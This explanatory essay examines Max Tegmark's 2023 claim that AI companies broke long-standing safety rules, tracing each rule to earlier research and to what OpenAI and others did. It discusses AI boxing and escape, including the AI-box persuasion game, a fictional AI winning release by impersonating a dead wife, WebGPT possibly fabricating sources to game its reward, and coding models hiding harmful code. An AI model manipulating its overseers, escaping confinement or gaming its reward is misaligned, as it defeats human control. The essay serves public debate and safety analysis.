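# Max Tegmark's claim that AI companies broke the basic safety rules: no coding, no internet, no public API, no human psychology

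## What did Tegmark say, and where?

Max Tegmark is a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the author of *Life 3.0*, and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked on the large-scale risks of new technologies since 2014. In April 2023, he accused AI companies of doing what safety researchers had long warned against: teaching AI systems to write code, connecting them to the internet, and letting them learn how to manipulate people. He made the accusation twice within two weeks, first on a podcast and then in TIME magazine, where he presented it as a checklist of "Don'ts".

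Tegmark claims both that researchers had laid down such rules before 2023 and that companies did what the rules forbid. Evidence for the second claim doesn't support the first, because a company could have connected its model to the internet even if nobody had ever told it not to.

### The pause letter

Both statements came in the weeks after the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter whose signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, is a large language model, an AI system that learns to predict text and can then answer questions and write code. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. They complained of an "out-of-control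 race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control.

The letter is dated 22 March, but Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and Mila's founder, signed it on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its staff wrote the text in consultation with experts, including Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and that the pause would not affect most AI research or any product already on the market. TIME corrected a profile of Tegmark that had wrongly described the demand as a halt to all AI development and given the number of signatories as 3,000 instead of more than 30,000.

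The only item from Tegmark's later lists that appears in the letter is the complaint about a race. The letter contains no objection to teaching AI to code, connecting it to the internet or opening it to outside developers. The signatories did ask laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months developing "shared safety protocols", which implies that the laboratories had no adequate ones in common.

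The letter did not lead to a pause. Six months after it came out, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, which he saw as caught in a "race to the bottom".

### What the rules were meant to prevent

The reasoning behind the rules depends on the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. In his TIME essay *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) used AGI to mean AI that can learn and perform most intellectual tasks that people can, "including AI development". Superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level.

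The argument depends on the words about AI development, because a machine that can do everything its engineers do can also design its successor, which can design a better one still, and so on. This is called recursive self-improvement, and in the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good called the runaway growth that might follow an "intelligence explosion". Tegmark conceded that people already use this year's technology to build next year's. But fewer humans would take part in each round until none did, and the time between doublings could then shrink from years to weeks or hours. The process would continue until it reached the physical limits on computation.

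He did not think a language model would get there just by growing larger. He argued that much better designs must exist, because Einstein's brain outdid GPT-4 at physics with much less data and 12 watts of power. He said people would use an AGI to look for these designs.

Tegmark raised this concern again in a Democracy Now! interview from July 2026, *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*. He described full recursive self-improvement as pressing a button on one version of ChatGPT and coming back later to find that it had made the next version. He called for a red line against such self-improvement.

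### Episode 371

Lex Fridman released his podcast interview with Tegmark on 13 April 2023. The rules come up at three points in the conversation, which runs for more than two and a half hours. The main passage is in a machine-generated transcript of a clip titled *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*.

Tegmark had been saying that AI was advancing faster than people had expected, while policy and technical safety research lagged. He said much of that research had depended on large language models falling short of AGI, in which case developers would have to build something they understood and could perhaps prove safe. Fridman then raised the view of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that companies should release systems early and often, while they are still weak enough to learn from safely.

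Tegmark replied that companies had already taken the dangerous steps, starting with teaching AI to write code. He said "a lot of safety researchers" had for many years considered this one of the most dangerous things anyone could do with an AI, because it is the first step towards recursive self-improvement and could take a system from AGI to much higher levels. "Oops," he added, "we've done that."

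Tegmark's next rule was not to connect an AI to the internet. He said connecting it meant letting it visit websites, download things on its own and talk to people. He gave no separate reason for the rule, but retold a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, about critics who had once assured Yudkowsky that developers would of course keep a really strong AI in a box. The reason is implicit in the joke, since boxing an AI means cutting it off from the outside world so that people can study it before it can affect anything.

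For the rule against teaching AI human psychology, Tegmark cited Stuart Russell, who he said had long argued that we should never teach AI anything about humans, especially their psychology and how to manipulate them. For example, Tegmark said, an AI could learn everything it needed to cure cancer, but it should not read the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book on cognitive biases. His immediate concern was that some people would use systems with this knowledge to manipulate others for profit and power. Later, he said, an AI with the same skill might persuade people to let it escape whatever precautions they had set up.

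His example of the breach was social media recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what a user sees next, rather than chatbots. He said these algorithms had learned that anger keeps people looking at their screens and so sells advertising. They were in use years before GPT-4. The proposed ban on psychology texts would have made no difference to them, because they learned what holds people's attention from users' behaviour, not from Kahneman's book.

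Tegmark credited the rule against coding to "a lot of safety researchers", and probably meant to credit them with the internet rule too, since he went straight on to it. He credited the point about psychology to Russell alone. He cited no book or paper for any of these rules.

Later in the episode, he described the same items as fears he had held many years before, which is weaker evidence of a rule than a warning from a whole field. *The Case for Halting AI Development*, Video Highlight's machine-made summary of the full conversation, adds the API to the fears in this passage. A public API (application programming interface) lets any paying developer's software call on a company's AI model. Tegmark saw GPT-4 as an "oracle" that answered questions and had no goals of its own. An API removes that reassurance, because outsiders can write an agent, a program that pursues a task over many steps,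 and have it consult the oracle repeatedly. The summary is too garbled to serve as a record of Tegmark's words, and the TIME essay is a better source for the rule itself.

The third passage followed a question about whether OpenAI should make GPT-4 open source, which Tegmark opposed. According to Video Highlight, he worried most that large language models would become a "bootloader" for more powerful AI, as a small start-up program loads a larger one. He therefore thought companies should not train them on code, put them behind an API or give them information about how to manipulate humans. Yet elsewhere in the conversation he called GPT-4 "a baby technology" and said that the systems he feared would look nothing like a language model. So the rules, as he put them on the podcast, were indirect precautions, meant to keep today's models from having skills that somebody could use to build more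 powerful systems.

### The list in TIME

Tegmark based his essay of 25 April on *Don't Look Up*, a film in which the public and its leaders ignore scientists who have found a comet heading for Earth. He changed the comet to an asteroid, which stands for superintelligence, and went through the excuses he kept hearing about it, each under its own heading. Under "We've already taken all necessary precautions" he gave a "Don't-do-list" for powerful AI, which he said summarized "conventional past wisdom" on avoiding an intelligence explosion.

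The table sets the two versions side by side, with a short name for each rule.

| Rule | Podcast, 13 April 2023 | TIME, 25 April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding rule | Coding is the first step towards recursive self-improvement | Same reason |
| Internet rule | Do not let it browse, download and talk to people; keep it boxed for study | Let it learn only the minimum it needs to help us, not how to manipulate us or gain power |
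| Psychology rule | A separate item, credited to Russell | No separate item; the ban on learning manipulation falls under the internet rule |
| API rule | Comes up later in the episode; outsiders could build agents on the model | Keep "nefarious actors" from using it within their code |
| Arms-race rule | Not an item in the main passage, though he blames competition throughout | A race gives everyone a reason to put speed before safety |

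The internet rule changed meaning in those twelve days. On the podcast it was about what an AI does online, but the reason given for it in TIME is about what an AI learns. A chatbot with no browser follows the podcast version, but it breaks the TIME version if its makers trained it on a large part of the web, including the manipulation found there.

The arms-race rule also differs from the others because a single company can decide not to offer an API but cannot call off a race by itself. As Tegmark wrote, "No player can pause alone." Later in the essay, he rejected the term "arms race" for the pursuit of superintelligence because an arms race has a winner, and he thought "suicide race" was more accurate.

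Tegmark was vaguer in the essay than on the podcast about where the rules came from, and no longer mentioned Russell or the safety researchers. He linked to sources for many other statements, including a survey of AI researchers on the risk of extinction, but not for the list. He criticised industry more strongly, however. On the podcast he had spoken of things that were dangerous to do. In the essay he presented the list as "rules" and wrote that, by "violating all of these", industry had shown itself incapable of self-regulation. He believed that the heads of the AGI companies had the best intentions, but wrote that commercial and geopolitical pressure made it hard for them to stop.

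Tegmark did not define "powerful AI", and whether companies had broken the rules depends on what the term covers. If it means AGI or something close to it, then the rules did not apply to GPT-4 and nobody had yet broken the first three. The charge that industry had violated all of them requires a broader definition that includes the models of 2023. His podcast remarks about language models as a bootloader offer an argument for that definition, but the essay did not include it.

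### How the list spread

Most early coverage focused on the asteroid comparison rather than the list. Business Today (2023) and IBTimes India both centred their reports on the comparison with the film.

The fullest retelling came from the actor George Takei, in *Four Don’t Dos That We Already Did With AI*, an issue of his newsletter. Takei quoted Tegmark's introduction and all four rules, wrote that the list had made his stomach drop, and went through it item by item to show that "we've already done it". He noted that ChatGPT wrote programs and had been connected to the internet on 23 March 2023. Shopify, Snapchat and Duolingo had built its technology into their products, and Google and the Chinese company Baidu had responded with their own chatbots. This partly checks the claim about what the companies did, but Takei did not ask who had laid down the rules, or when. He also dropped the restriction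 to powerful AI, and in his retelling Tegmark had warned against giving ChatGPT itself a public API.

Maggie Harrison Dupré was more sceptical in *MIT Professor Compares Ignoring AGI to “Don’t Look Up”*, an article for the technology site Futurism. She noted that many experts doubt AGI will ever arrive, and that a Microsoft paper Tegmark relied on had not been peer reviewed and read rather like marketing. She was less critical of his list of rules, covering coding, the internet and the API in half a sentence as things Tegmark argued "we shouldn't have" done. She left out his statement that these rules were conventional wisdom, so her article presented them as one professor's opinion without indicating that he was also making a historical claim that could be checked.

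## Had AI safety researchers laid down these rules?

Safety researchers had plainly warned against a race before 2023, and several had proposed keeping a very powerful AI off the internet. The other three rules have less basis in earlier safety research. Writers had worried since the 1960s about machines that design better machines, but the best-known of them did not advise against teaching AI to program. The psychology rule is hard to reconcile with Stuart Russell's published views, and the API rule seems to have been new in 2023.

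### The Asilomar principles

The field's closest thing to an agreed rulebook is the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 short statements from Tegmark's own Future of Life Institute. More than 100 researchers and other thinkers drew it up at a meeting in Asilomar, California, in January 2017, and over 5,700 people have signed it. If Tegmark's five rules were conventional wisdom, the list should include them.

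Only the arms-race rule appears in the Asilomar AI Principles. Under Principle 5, teams should cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". (Principle 18, titled "AI Arms Race", is about lethal autonomous weapons.) Principle 22 does not forbid recursive self-improvement, the danger behind the coding rule, but requires "strict safety and control measures" for any system designed to improve or copy itself rapidly. No principle covers teaching AI to code, connecting it to the internet, opening it to outside developers or keeping it ignorant of human psychology.

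The organisers kept a principle only if at least 90 per cent of attendees agreed with it, so they would have dropped a ban that half supported. Some of the researchers there may therefore have supported the missing rules. But Tegmark's phrase in TIME, "conventional past wisdom", implies broad agreement, and the meeting reached no such agreement on four of his five rules.

Researchers had also worked out why a race would be dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Teams differ in skill, and each chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest skill after subtracting that slowdown. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely a disaster. Adding teams or making them more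 hostile to each other can raise the risk and, more surprisingly, so can letting them see their rivals' progress. The arms-race rule was therefore both stated and backed by an argument, although the Asilomar version calls for cooperation on safety, not for an end to competition.

### Coding

The worry behind the coding rule goes back to I. J. Good's 1965 paper on the "ultraintelligent machine", a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that such a machine could set off an intelligence explosion, so it would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He still favored building one, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early.

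Yudkowsky gave the idea a more practical form around 2001 with "seed AI", a system that starts with modest abilities but can rewrite its own design. Such a system has to know how to program. Yudkowsky was proposing to build one at the time, so he wanted it to be good at coding. He later became one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he started from Good's paragraph and asked how much an AI would gain by using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, which he treated as an open problem.

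Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide audience. He described a seed AI that relies on its programmers at first but eventually becomes better at AI design than they are. From then on, most of its progress comes from its own work. His remedies either limit what the AI can do or give it motives that make it safe without such limits.

Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom did not make a rule against teaching AI to code, though these texts could easily suggest one, because an AI that can't program can't rewrite itself. They were picturing a machine able to redesign an AI, and a model that completes a few lines of code for a web page may not have seemed part of the same problem. Tegmark was right that researchers had long thought recursive self-improvement very dangerous. There is much less evidence that "a lot of safety researchers" warned, as he claimed, that teaching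 an AI to write code was itself among the most dangerous things anyone could do.

### The internet and the box

The internet rule is better documented because it is part of boxing, which researchers debated for more than a decade. Much of the debate was about what Bostrom named an oracle, a superintelligent system that can act only by answering questions. LessWrong, the main online forum for AI risk, notes in its entry *Oracle AI* that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) discussed the safety of oracles at length in *Thinking Inside the Box*. *Thinking Inside the Box* covers methods of controlling an oracle, including physical isolation, limits on which questions people may ask it, and defences against it manipulating its handlers. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

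The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy was more willing to recommend boxing an AI. In a 2012 paper, he borrowed the "confinement problem" from computer security, the problem of stopping a program from leaking information, and proposed a protocol for confining an AI. He argued that it might delay the harm from a superintelligence while still letting people get some use out of it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also treated cutting an AI off from communication networks as an obvious part of boxing. Both texts state the rule against internet access fairly directly, but they apply it to superintelligence, not to chatbots.

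Yudkowsky was boxing's best-known critic. He and Nate Soares set out his old argument in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that anyone can make an AI harmless by burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete, but then it can't cure cancer or invent anything. To be useful, it needs some channel to the outside world. In their example, the AI may talk only to one person, Alice, who follows its instructions for building a new technology. If no human could have invented the technology, Alice will be doing many things she doesn't understand, and in effect she becomes the AI's arms and legs. Inspecting the design beforehand would not help much, because it would be like checking a machine built by aliens who had a strong motive to deceive her.

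This argument works even if Alice never wants to let the AI out. Yudkowsky used a role-playing game, described in *AI-Box Experiment*, to argue that she might be talked into it. Two people talk by text for up to two hours, one playing the AI and the other a gatekeeper who can release it. The AI player won three of five games, and the players agreed never to reveal how. Yudkowsky says that he once staked nothing against a gatekeeper's $20 and won by persuasion alone, without offering a bribe. Five secret games between humans are weak evidence of how often a superintelligence would succeed, but they were a fair answer to people who thought that a gatekeeper need only keep saying no.

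In *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, Tegmark retold a Yudkowsky tweet in which Yudkowsky's critics had promised that a strong AI would stay in a box. He described the tweet as a meme with the punchline "let's make a chatbot". Tegmark gave neither its date nor its exact wording, but the story matches one that Yudkowsky and Soares tell, in which sceptics around 2010 objected that nobody would be dumb enough to give an AI much freedom. Yudkowsky replied that developers would want to use the AI, and that a box would fail if they did.

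The joke is therefore poor evidence that safety researchers had laid down the internet rule, but better evidence that people on both sides expected some kind of box. When OpenAI announced plugins in March 2023 that let ChatGPT browse the web and use other companies' services, a commenter quoted in *ChatGPT plugins the beginning of the end* wrote of being "in shock". The commenter had always thought boxing was risky because the AI might escape or somebody might let it out, but had not thought it likely that a company would simply start with the AI outside the box.

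One commenter on *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box*, a post about the same announcement, blamed the safety community itself. In the commenter's account, Yudkowsky warned of disaster, optimists suggested keeping AI in a box, he persuaded them that boxes don't work, and twenty years later developers concluded that they needn't bother with one. The commenter accepted Yudkowsky's argument but found it strange to complain about the result when "no one ever said" that boxing needed to happen. The commenter thought OpenAI might have released plugins a year or two later, or never, if safety researchers had pushed hard for boxing, but admitted that nobody can know.

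Another participant objected to Yudkowsky's standard of proof. If any security measure with a visible flaw is worthless, the participant argued, then nothing short of giving up AI altogether is worth doing. An imperfect box might still slow an AI down, limit the damage or give people an early warning. One forum member made a similar point with chess. A strong program playing without its queen can still beat an ordinary player, but the human usually wins if the program also plays without its rooks. Handicaps add up, and the number needed depends on the opponent's strength.

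This is a good reply to the argument about Alice for the models of 2023. Alice's problem is that she can't understand the AI's requests, but people could still check most of what GPT-4 produced, so keeping it offline might have reduced some risks without making it useless. The reply is much weaker for a superintelligence, which is the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

"No one ever said" goes too far. Yampolskiy had recommended confinement while accepting that it might only gain time, and in 2022 forum members were already arguing over whether OpenAI should have given an experimental model access to the web. But the safety community had no agreed demand that AI companies keep their current models offline. Supporters of Tegmark's internet rule had mostly meant it for much stronger systems, and the field's most prominent pessimist had spent years explaining why it would fail.

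### Psychology

Tegmark credited the psychology rule to Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. But Russell's best-known proposal depends on machines learning about people. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that developers go wrong by giving machines fixed objectives, because a machine will pursue a badly chosen objective however much people object. He offered three principles instead, which 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe* sets out. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

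A machine of this kind has to study people closely. In the interview, Russell gave the example of a person at a cash machine. An observer who sees someone press the buttons and take the money infers that the person wanted cash. If the person then steps back and repeats this in front of a camera, the observer infers that it is a scene from a film. Russell wanted machines to make similar inferences. He also suggested that they learn from books, including novels, which show what characters choose and sometimes why. From these sources, a machine could form a general picture of human preferences and then adjust it to the individual it was serving.

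The proposal might be compatible with the rule if one could teach a machine what people want without teaching it how to manipulate them, but Russell's method makes the two hard to separate. As he told the physicist Sean Carroll in Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, people don't behave rationally, because working out the best action is often too hard for any computer, let alone a brain. A machine that ignored this would misread what people want. In *Human Compatible*, Russell gave the example of the Go champion Lee Sedol, whose losing moves against the program AlphaGo don't mean that he wanted to lose. To avoid such mistakes, a machine needs to know how human judgement goes wrong, which is the subject of the Kahneman book that Tegmark wanted to keep from it.

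Russell did warn about manipulation. In his account, social media algorithms designed to maximise clicks or viewing time learned to do so by changing their users as well as by pleasing them. People with strong and predictable opinions are easier to recommend videos to, so pushing users towards such opinions increases clicks or viewing time. He also argued in the book for a right to "mental security", meaning protection from being fed falsehoods. But he blamed the algorithms' behaviour on their objective, rather than on their knowledge of people.

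Russell may have suggested the rule to Tegmark in conversation, since the two know each other well enough that Russell joked about him while talking to Carroll. But Russell's published recommendation is close to the reverse of "never teach AI anything about humans".

Bostrom is a more plausible source. His *Superintelligence* describes "stunting", a method of control that limits an AI's mental abilities or the information it can get. An AI that knew nothing about people would presumably find it harder to manipulate them. But Bostrom discussed stunting as an option with serious drawbacks, not as a rule. A stunted AI is less useful, and a superintelligence might work out a good deal about its makers from very little, such as the design choices in its own code.

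A commenter under *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* recalled having suggested in 2022 that developers train an AI on data with every reference to humans and computers removed. This is close to the psychology rule and would also have satisfied the coding rule. The developers would keep the AI in a sealed test environment and sell the games or artworks it made, after checking them for anything dangerous. By this account, safety researchers answered that the plan might gain a little time but would not hold against an extremely superhuman AI. Some months later, after seeing what companies were doing, they began to find it more reasonable. If this one commenter's sarcastic recollection is accurate, some of the people Tegmark was citing had rejected two of his rules only a year before he presented them as established.

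### The API

The API rule has the least precedent of the five, though parts of the reasoning behind it are older. Bostrom had warned that an oracle would give great power to whoever controlled it, and in 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that people would turn passive AI tools into agents because agents are more useful. Neither point amounts to a rule against letting outside developers build on a model. Bostrom's worry was in some tension with such a rule, since a company that keeps its oracle to itself also keeps the power. OpenAI presented the opening of its first API for language models in 2020 partly as a safety measure.

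The closest match to Tegmark's reasoning is *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box*, a post published a few weeks before his podcast appearance. It called direct access to the internet and to other software about the least safe option available, but noted that the API had already made much of this possible. Any developer could put calls to GPT-4 inside a program and run them in a loop. Plugins made this easier for people who couldn't code, and OpenAI had also trained the model in when to use them, but the post concluded that the more basic step, offering the API, had already been taken. This criticism came after the fact and was only weeks old in April 2023, so it hardly counts as established advice that the companies ignored.

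### What Tegmark himself had said

Tegmark attributed the warnings to other researchers, but he had himself been speaking and writing about AI's risks for years. His earlier interviews on the same podcast offer limited support for the rules. In the first episode, from 2018, he explained how a machine might come to protect itself without anyone intending it. A robot sent to buy ingredients for an Italian dinner has a reason to fight off a mugger, because it can't cook if somebody breaks it. In his 2021 interview with Fridman, he said that the harm from automation so far had come from people trusting systems they didn't understand. He cited the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the trading firm Knight Capital, whose new software lost about $10 million a minute for 44 minutes. He was working on a remedy that isn't on his later list, which was to turn neural networks into something people could read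 and check.

His book *Life 3.0* (2017) is much closer to it. It opens with a story about the Omega Team, a secret group inside a technology company that builds an AI called Prometheus. The team keeps Prometheus off the internet because they fear it will escape, but they give it a copy of much of the web to learn from. In a later chapter, Tegmark imagines ways it might escape anyway. In one, it studies a member of the team and wins him over by impersonating his dead wife. The book therefore describes the dangers behind the internet and psychology rules six years before the podcast. It also describes the danger behind the coding rule, but the Omega Team takes that risk deliberately. Its members have read Good and want an intelligence explosion, so they train Prometheus above all to program AI systems.

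## Did the companies do these things, and what reasons did they give?

If Tegmark's rules apply to the models of the time, AI companies had plainly broken four of the five by 13 April 2023. They had sold outside developers access to their models, taught the models to code, connected them to the web and begun to race each other. They had broken the fifth rule, against teaching AI human psychology, only if it is read broadly. No company had set out to teach a chatbot how to manipulate people, but the web text that chatbots learn from includes a lot of psychology. OpenAI took most of these steps early. It generally published its view of the risks, and it usually defended a step by saying that the model was too weak to do serious harm.

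### Selling access to GPT-3

The API came first. In June 2020, OpenAI began letting outside developers build on GPT-3, a forerunner of GPT-4. The developers could send requests to GPT-3 but did not receive its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does.

OpenAI said that it needed the income and that few developers could have run such a large model themselves. It also argued that an API was safer than publishing the weights. The company could not predict what people would do with GPT-3, but it could cut off a customer who did harm with it. Nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. This is a good argument against publishing weights, but Tegmark was comparing the API with giving outsiders no access at all.

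*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's paper on its first coding model, lists safeguards that an API makes possible: reviewing customers, restricting what they use the model for, monitoring them and limiting how many requests they send. These measures work best against customers whose requests look suspicious. They do less about the agents that worried Tegmark, because OpenAI sees each request but not the program that decides what to ask next and what to do with the answer.

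An API also restricts only the models that a company keeps to itself. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) reported that the strongest coding models were not public, but several weaker ones were. The paper released another public model, PolyCoder, which was better than OpenAI's at predicting code in the language C, and called the release a step towards "democratization".

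OpenAI dropped the API's waiting list in November 2021. In March 2023, it put the model behind ChatGPT on the API at a tenth of the earlier price, with Instacart and Quizlet among the first customers.

### Teaching models to code

GPT-3 learned some programming by accident. Its training text came mostly from the web, which contains a lot of code, and OpenAI's researchers noticed that the model could write simple programs from a description. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI then created Codex, a model intended for programming, by further training smaller versions of GPT-3 on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work.

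To test Codex, OpenAI wrote 164 short programming problems and counted a problem as solved if the model's code passed a set of automatic checks. Codex solved 28.8 per cent at the first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts at each problem, Codex solved 70.2 per cent at least once. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, was already using a version of Codex in Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. OpenAI soon offered Codex on its API too.

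The main text of the paper covers seven kinds of risk, from programmers relying too much on Codex to its electricity use. They do not include recursive self-improvement, Tegmark's reason for the coding rule. Codex was far from being able to redesign an AI. Chen and colleagues expected a strong student to outperform it after one introductory course. Each extra step in a chain of simple instructions cut its success rate by a factor of two to three. Given four numbers and asked to add 3 to one, subtract 4 from two others and multiply all four together, it left out one of the subtractions and some of the numbers in the product.

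They did consider how another danger might grow in stronger models. When a user's code contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even when asked for correct code. It had learned to continue text in the most likely way, and bad code tends to come with more bad code. The gap grew with model size, so they expected the problem to get worse as models improved. They wrote that a much stronger model trained to win users' approval might produce code that looked fine on careful inspection but did something harmful. They thought Codex models did little to help people write malware "at their current level of capability", but warned that monitoring and rate limits might work less well for stronger models.

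When OpenAI ran Codex's programs itself, it used a sandbox, a sealed-off environment whose firewall blocked nearly all network connections, because the programs might be faulty or malicious. Copilot's users ran the same kind of code on their own machines, where the main protection was their own review of it.

### Connecting models to the web

ChatGPT could not open web pages when OpenAI released it in November 2022, although many users thought it could. In *Misconceptions about large language models*, the programmer Simon Willison described people pasting in a link and asking for a summary. ChatGPT would write one as if it had read the page.

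OpenAI had already built a model that could read web pages. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of GPT-3 with a text-only browser. The model could search Microsoft's Bing, follow links, scroll, search within a page and save quotations. After up to 100 actions, it wrote an answer with references. It learned from about 6,000 examples of people using the browser and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. The browser was meant to make answers more accurate and easier to check. In 56 per cent of comparisons, human judges preferred the best model's answers to those of the people it had learned from.

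WebGPT had live access to the web both during and after training, and the paper has a section on the risks. Nakano and colleagues wrote that if the model could fill in forms, it might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and training by reward would then reinforce that behaviour. They considered the risk "very low" because WebGPT could only search and follow existing links. They wrote that a capable enough system might find a way round that limit, citing *Crystal Society*, a science fiction novel by Max Harms, but they thought WebGPT was nowhere near that capable. They also cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on the dangers of much stronger models, and argued that the burden of proving web access safe should rise as models improve, even during training.

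The limit was a little weaker than it sounds. Following a link should only fetch a page, but one forum commenter pointed out that on badly designed websites it can also delete a file or ban a user. About six months before OpenAI tried the idea, Facebook's researchers published a chatbot that wrote search queries and received documents, though it couldn't move around the web by itself.

Microsoft gave the public a chatbot with web access in February 2023, when it added one built on an OpenAI model to Bing. *AI #1*, a blog roundup from that month, said the chatbot was at times "more than a little bit unhinged" and noted that it had alarmed people who had not worried about AI before. After a week, Microsoft wrote that very long conversations could confuse the chatbot, and that the only way to improve such a product was to have people use it. Two days later, Microsoft limited conversations to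 five questions.

OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins on 23 March, at first for a small group from a waiting list. It admitted that plugins might lead the model to take harmful or unintended actions, or help people commit fraud, and that its testers had found ways to make plugins without safeguards send spam. Like WebGPT, ChatGPT's own browser could only fetch pages. Some other plugins could do more. Zapier's, for example, connected ChatGPT to a user's other applications and let it draft and send emails.

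### Teaching models psychology

GPT-3's training text came from the web, books and Wikipedia, which contain plenty about persuasion, advertising and cognitive biases. If the rule forbids training an AI on any text about human psychology, then every large language model probably broke it, since leaving out a book such as Daniel Kahneman's would still leave many summaries of it. But the companies collected this text to teach models language and general knowledge. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed phishing and "social engineering" (tricking people into giving up information or access) among the likely abuses of the model.

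Some language models had begun to learn from people's reactions, like the recommendation algorithms in Tegmark's example. For WebGPT, OpenAI asked people which of two answers they preferred, trained a second model to predict their choices, and used it to pick the best of up to 64 answers. Nakano and colleagues warned that this rewards a model for choosing references that the judges will find convincing, even if those references give an unfair picture. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed. This is the best evidence that companies were breaking the psychology rule in a way that mattered, although a model that flatters a questioner's assumptions is still far from being able to persuade people to release it from confinement.

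### Joining a race

In its 2018 charter, years before it took part in an AI race, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a competition with no time for safety. It promised that if another safety-minded project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and help.

ChatGPT's success sped up the competition. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, presented the new Bing a day later, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the audience that the race was starting that day. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and Google opened Bard to the public a week later.

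In the safety report published with GPT-4, OpenAI said it was particularly concerned that racing could lower safety standards and speed up AI development. It had asked forecasters how the release might affect racing, and they predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model less would reduce the pressure to race. OpenAI released GPT-4 after about six months of safety work, without the further six-month delay. Google and others might have pressed on regardless, so the delay could have achieved less than the forecasters expected, but OpenAI knew what danger the arms-race rule was meant to prevent when it broke the rule.

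### How strong must a model be for the rules to apply?

Altman set out the general case for early release in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement that OpenAI published in February 2023. He argued that society would cope better if AGI arrived gradually, because people would get used to weaker systems, governments would have time to regulate them, and OpenAI would discover its mistakes while their consequences were still small. This policy of gradual release is known as iterative deployment. Altman accepted that the balance of benefits and risks might change as systems came closer to AGI, in which case OpenAI would change its plans.

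On this view, connecting a weak model to the internet can be a safety measure, because it shows people what goes wrong. Altman and Tegmark could agree that an AGI needs strict precautions and still disagree about GPT-4. Neither of them said how capable a model must be before the precautions should begin. OpenAI did let outside researchers at the Alignment Research Center test whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and gather resources without human help. These versions could not, which supports the claim that GPT-4 was too weak for the worst dangers.

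People had already argued over the same question in the case of OpenAI's WebGPT. In the week before Christmas 2021, a blogger on LessWrong used a Covid-19 news roundup to attack OpenAI for giving its AI internet access during training. The blogger wrote that even a completely average person should understand why "rule number one" is not to do that. A reader agreed that it could be a fatal mistake with an AGI, but said "there has to be some line" and that OpenAI had explained why it thought WebGPT was on the safe side. Without a line, the rule would seem to require anyone who starts thinking about AI to unplug their computer, whatever program it is running.

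The same reader suggested a better argument the blogger could make. When several groups consider a risky experiment, the group that goes ahead will often be the one that most underestimates the danger. A company's own judgement that its model is too weak to be dangerous is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

A longer argument followed in August 2022 in the comments on *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a post by Jacob Hilton, who had led the WebGPT project. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed that GPT-3 was not dangerous online. He objected to where the research was leading, arguing that training a model by reward on the open internet encourages it to act independently in a place where its actions can have permanent effects. He expected others to copy the approach. In this case, the reward training mattered less than he feared, since it added little and OpenAI left it out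 of WebGPT's three main versions.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had suggested the project, had told the team early on that the risk was far too small to worry about. He preferred giving weaker models more freedom to keeping stronger models isolated. He argued that developers should not build a clever, hostile AI that is safe only while it is offline, because one leak would be enough for a catastrophe. But he thought a weak model that cheated on the web would teach researchers a lot and do almost no harm. He would have thought differently if WebGPT had made up more than about 0.1 per cent of the risk from OpenAI's work.

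Habryka replied that the companies seemed to be counting on isolating their models anyway. OpenAI had just written that the models it hoped to use for safety research would not need unrestricted internet access. He also questioned why only extreme limits would help, since even a partial limit might make it harder for a model to learn to manipulate people.

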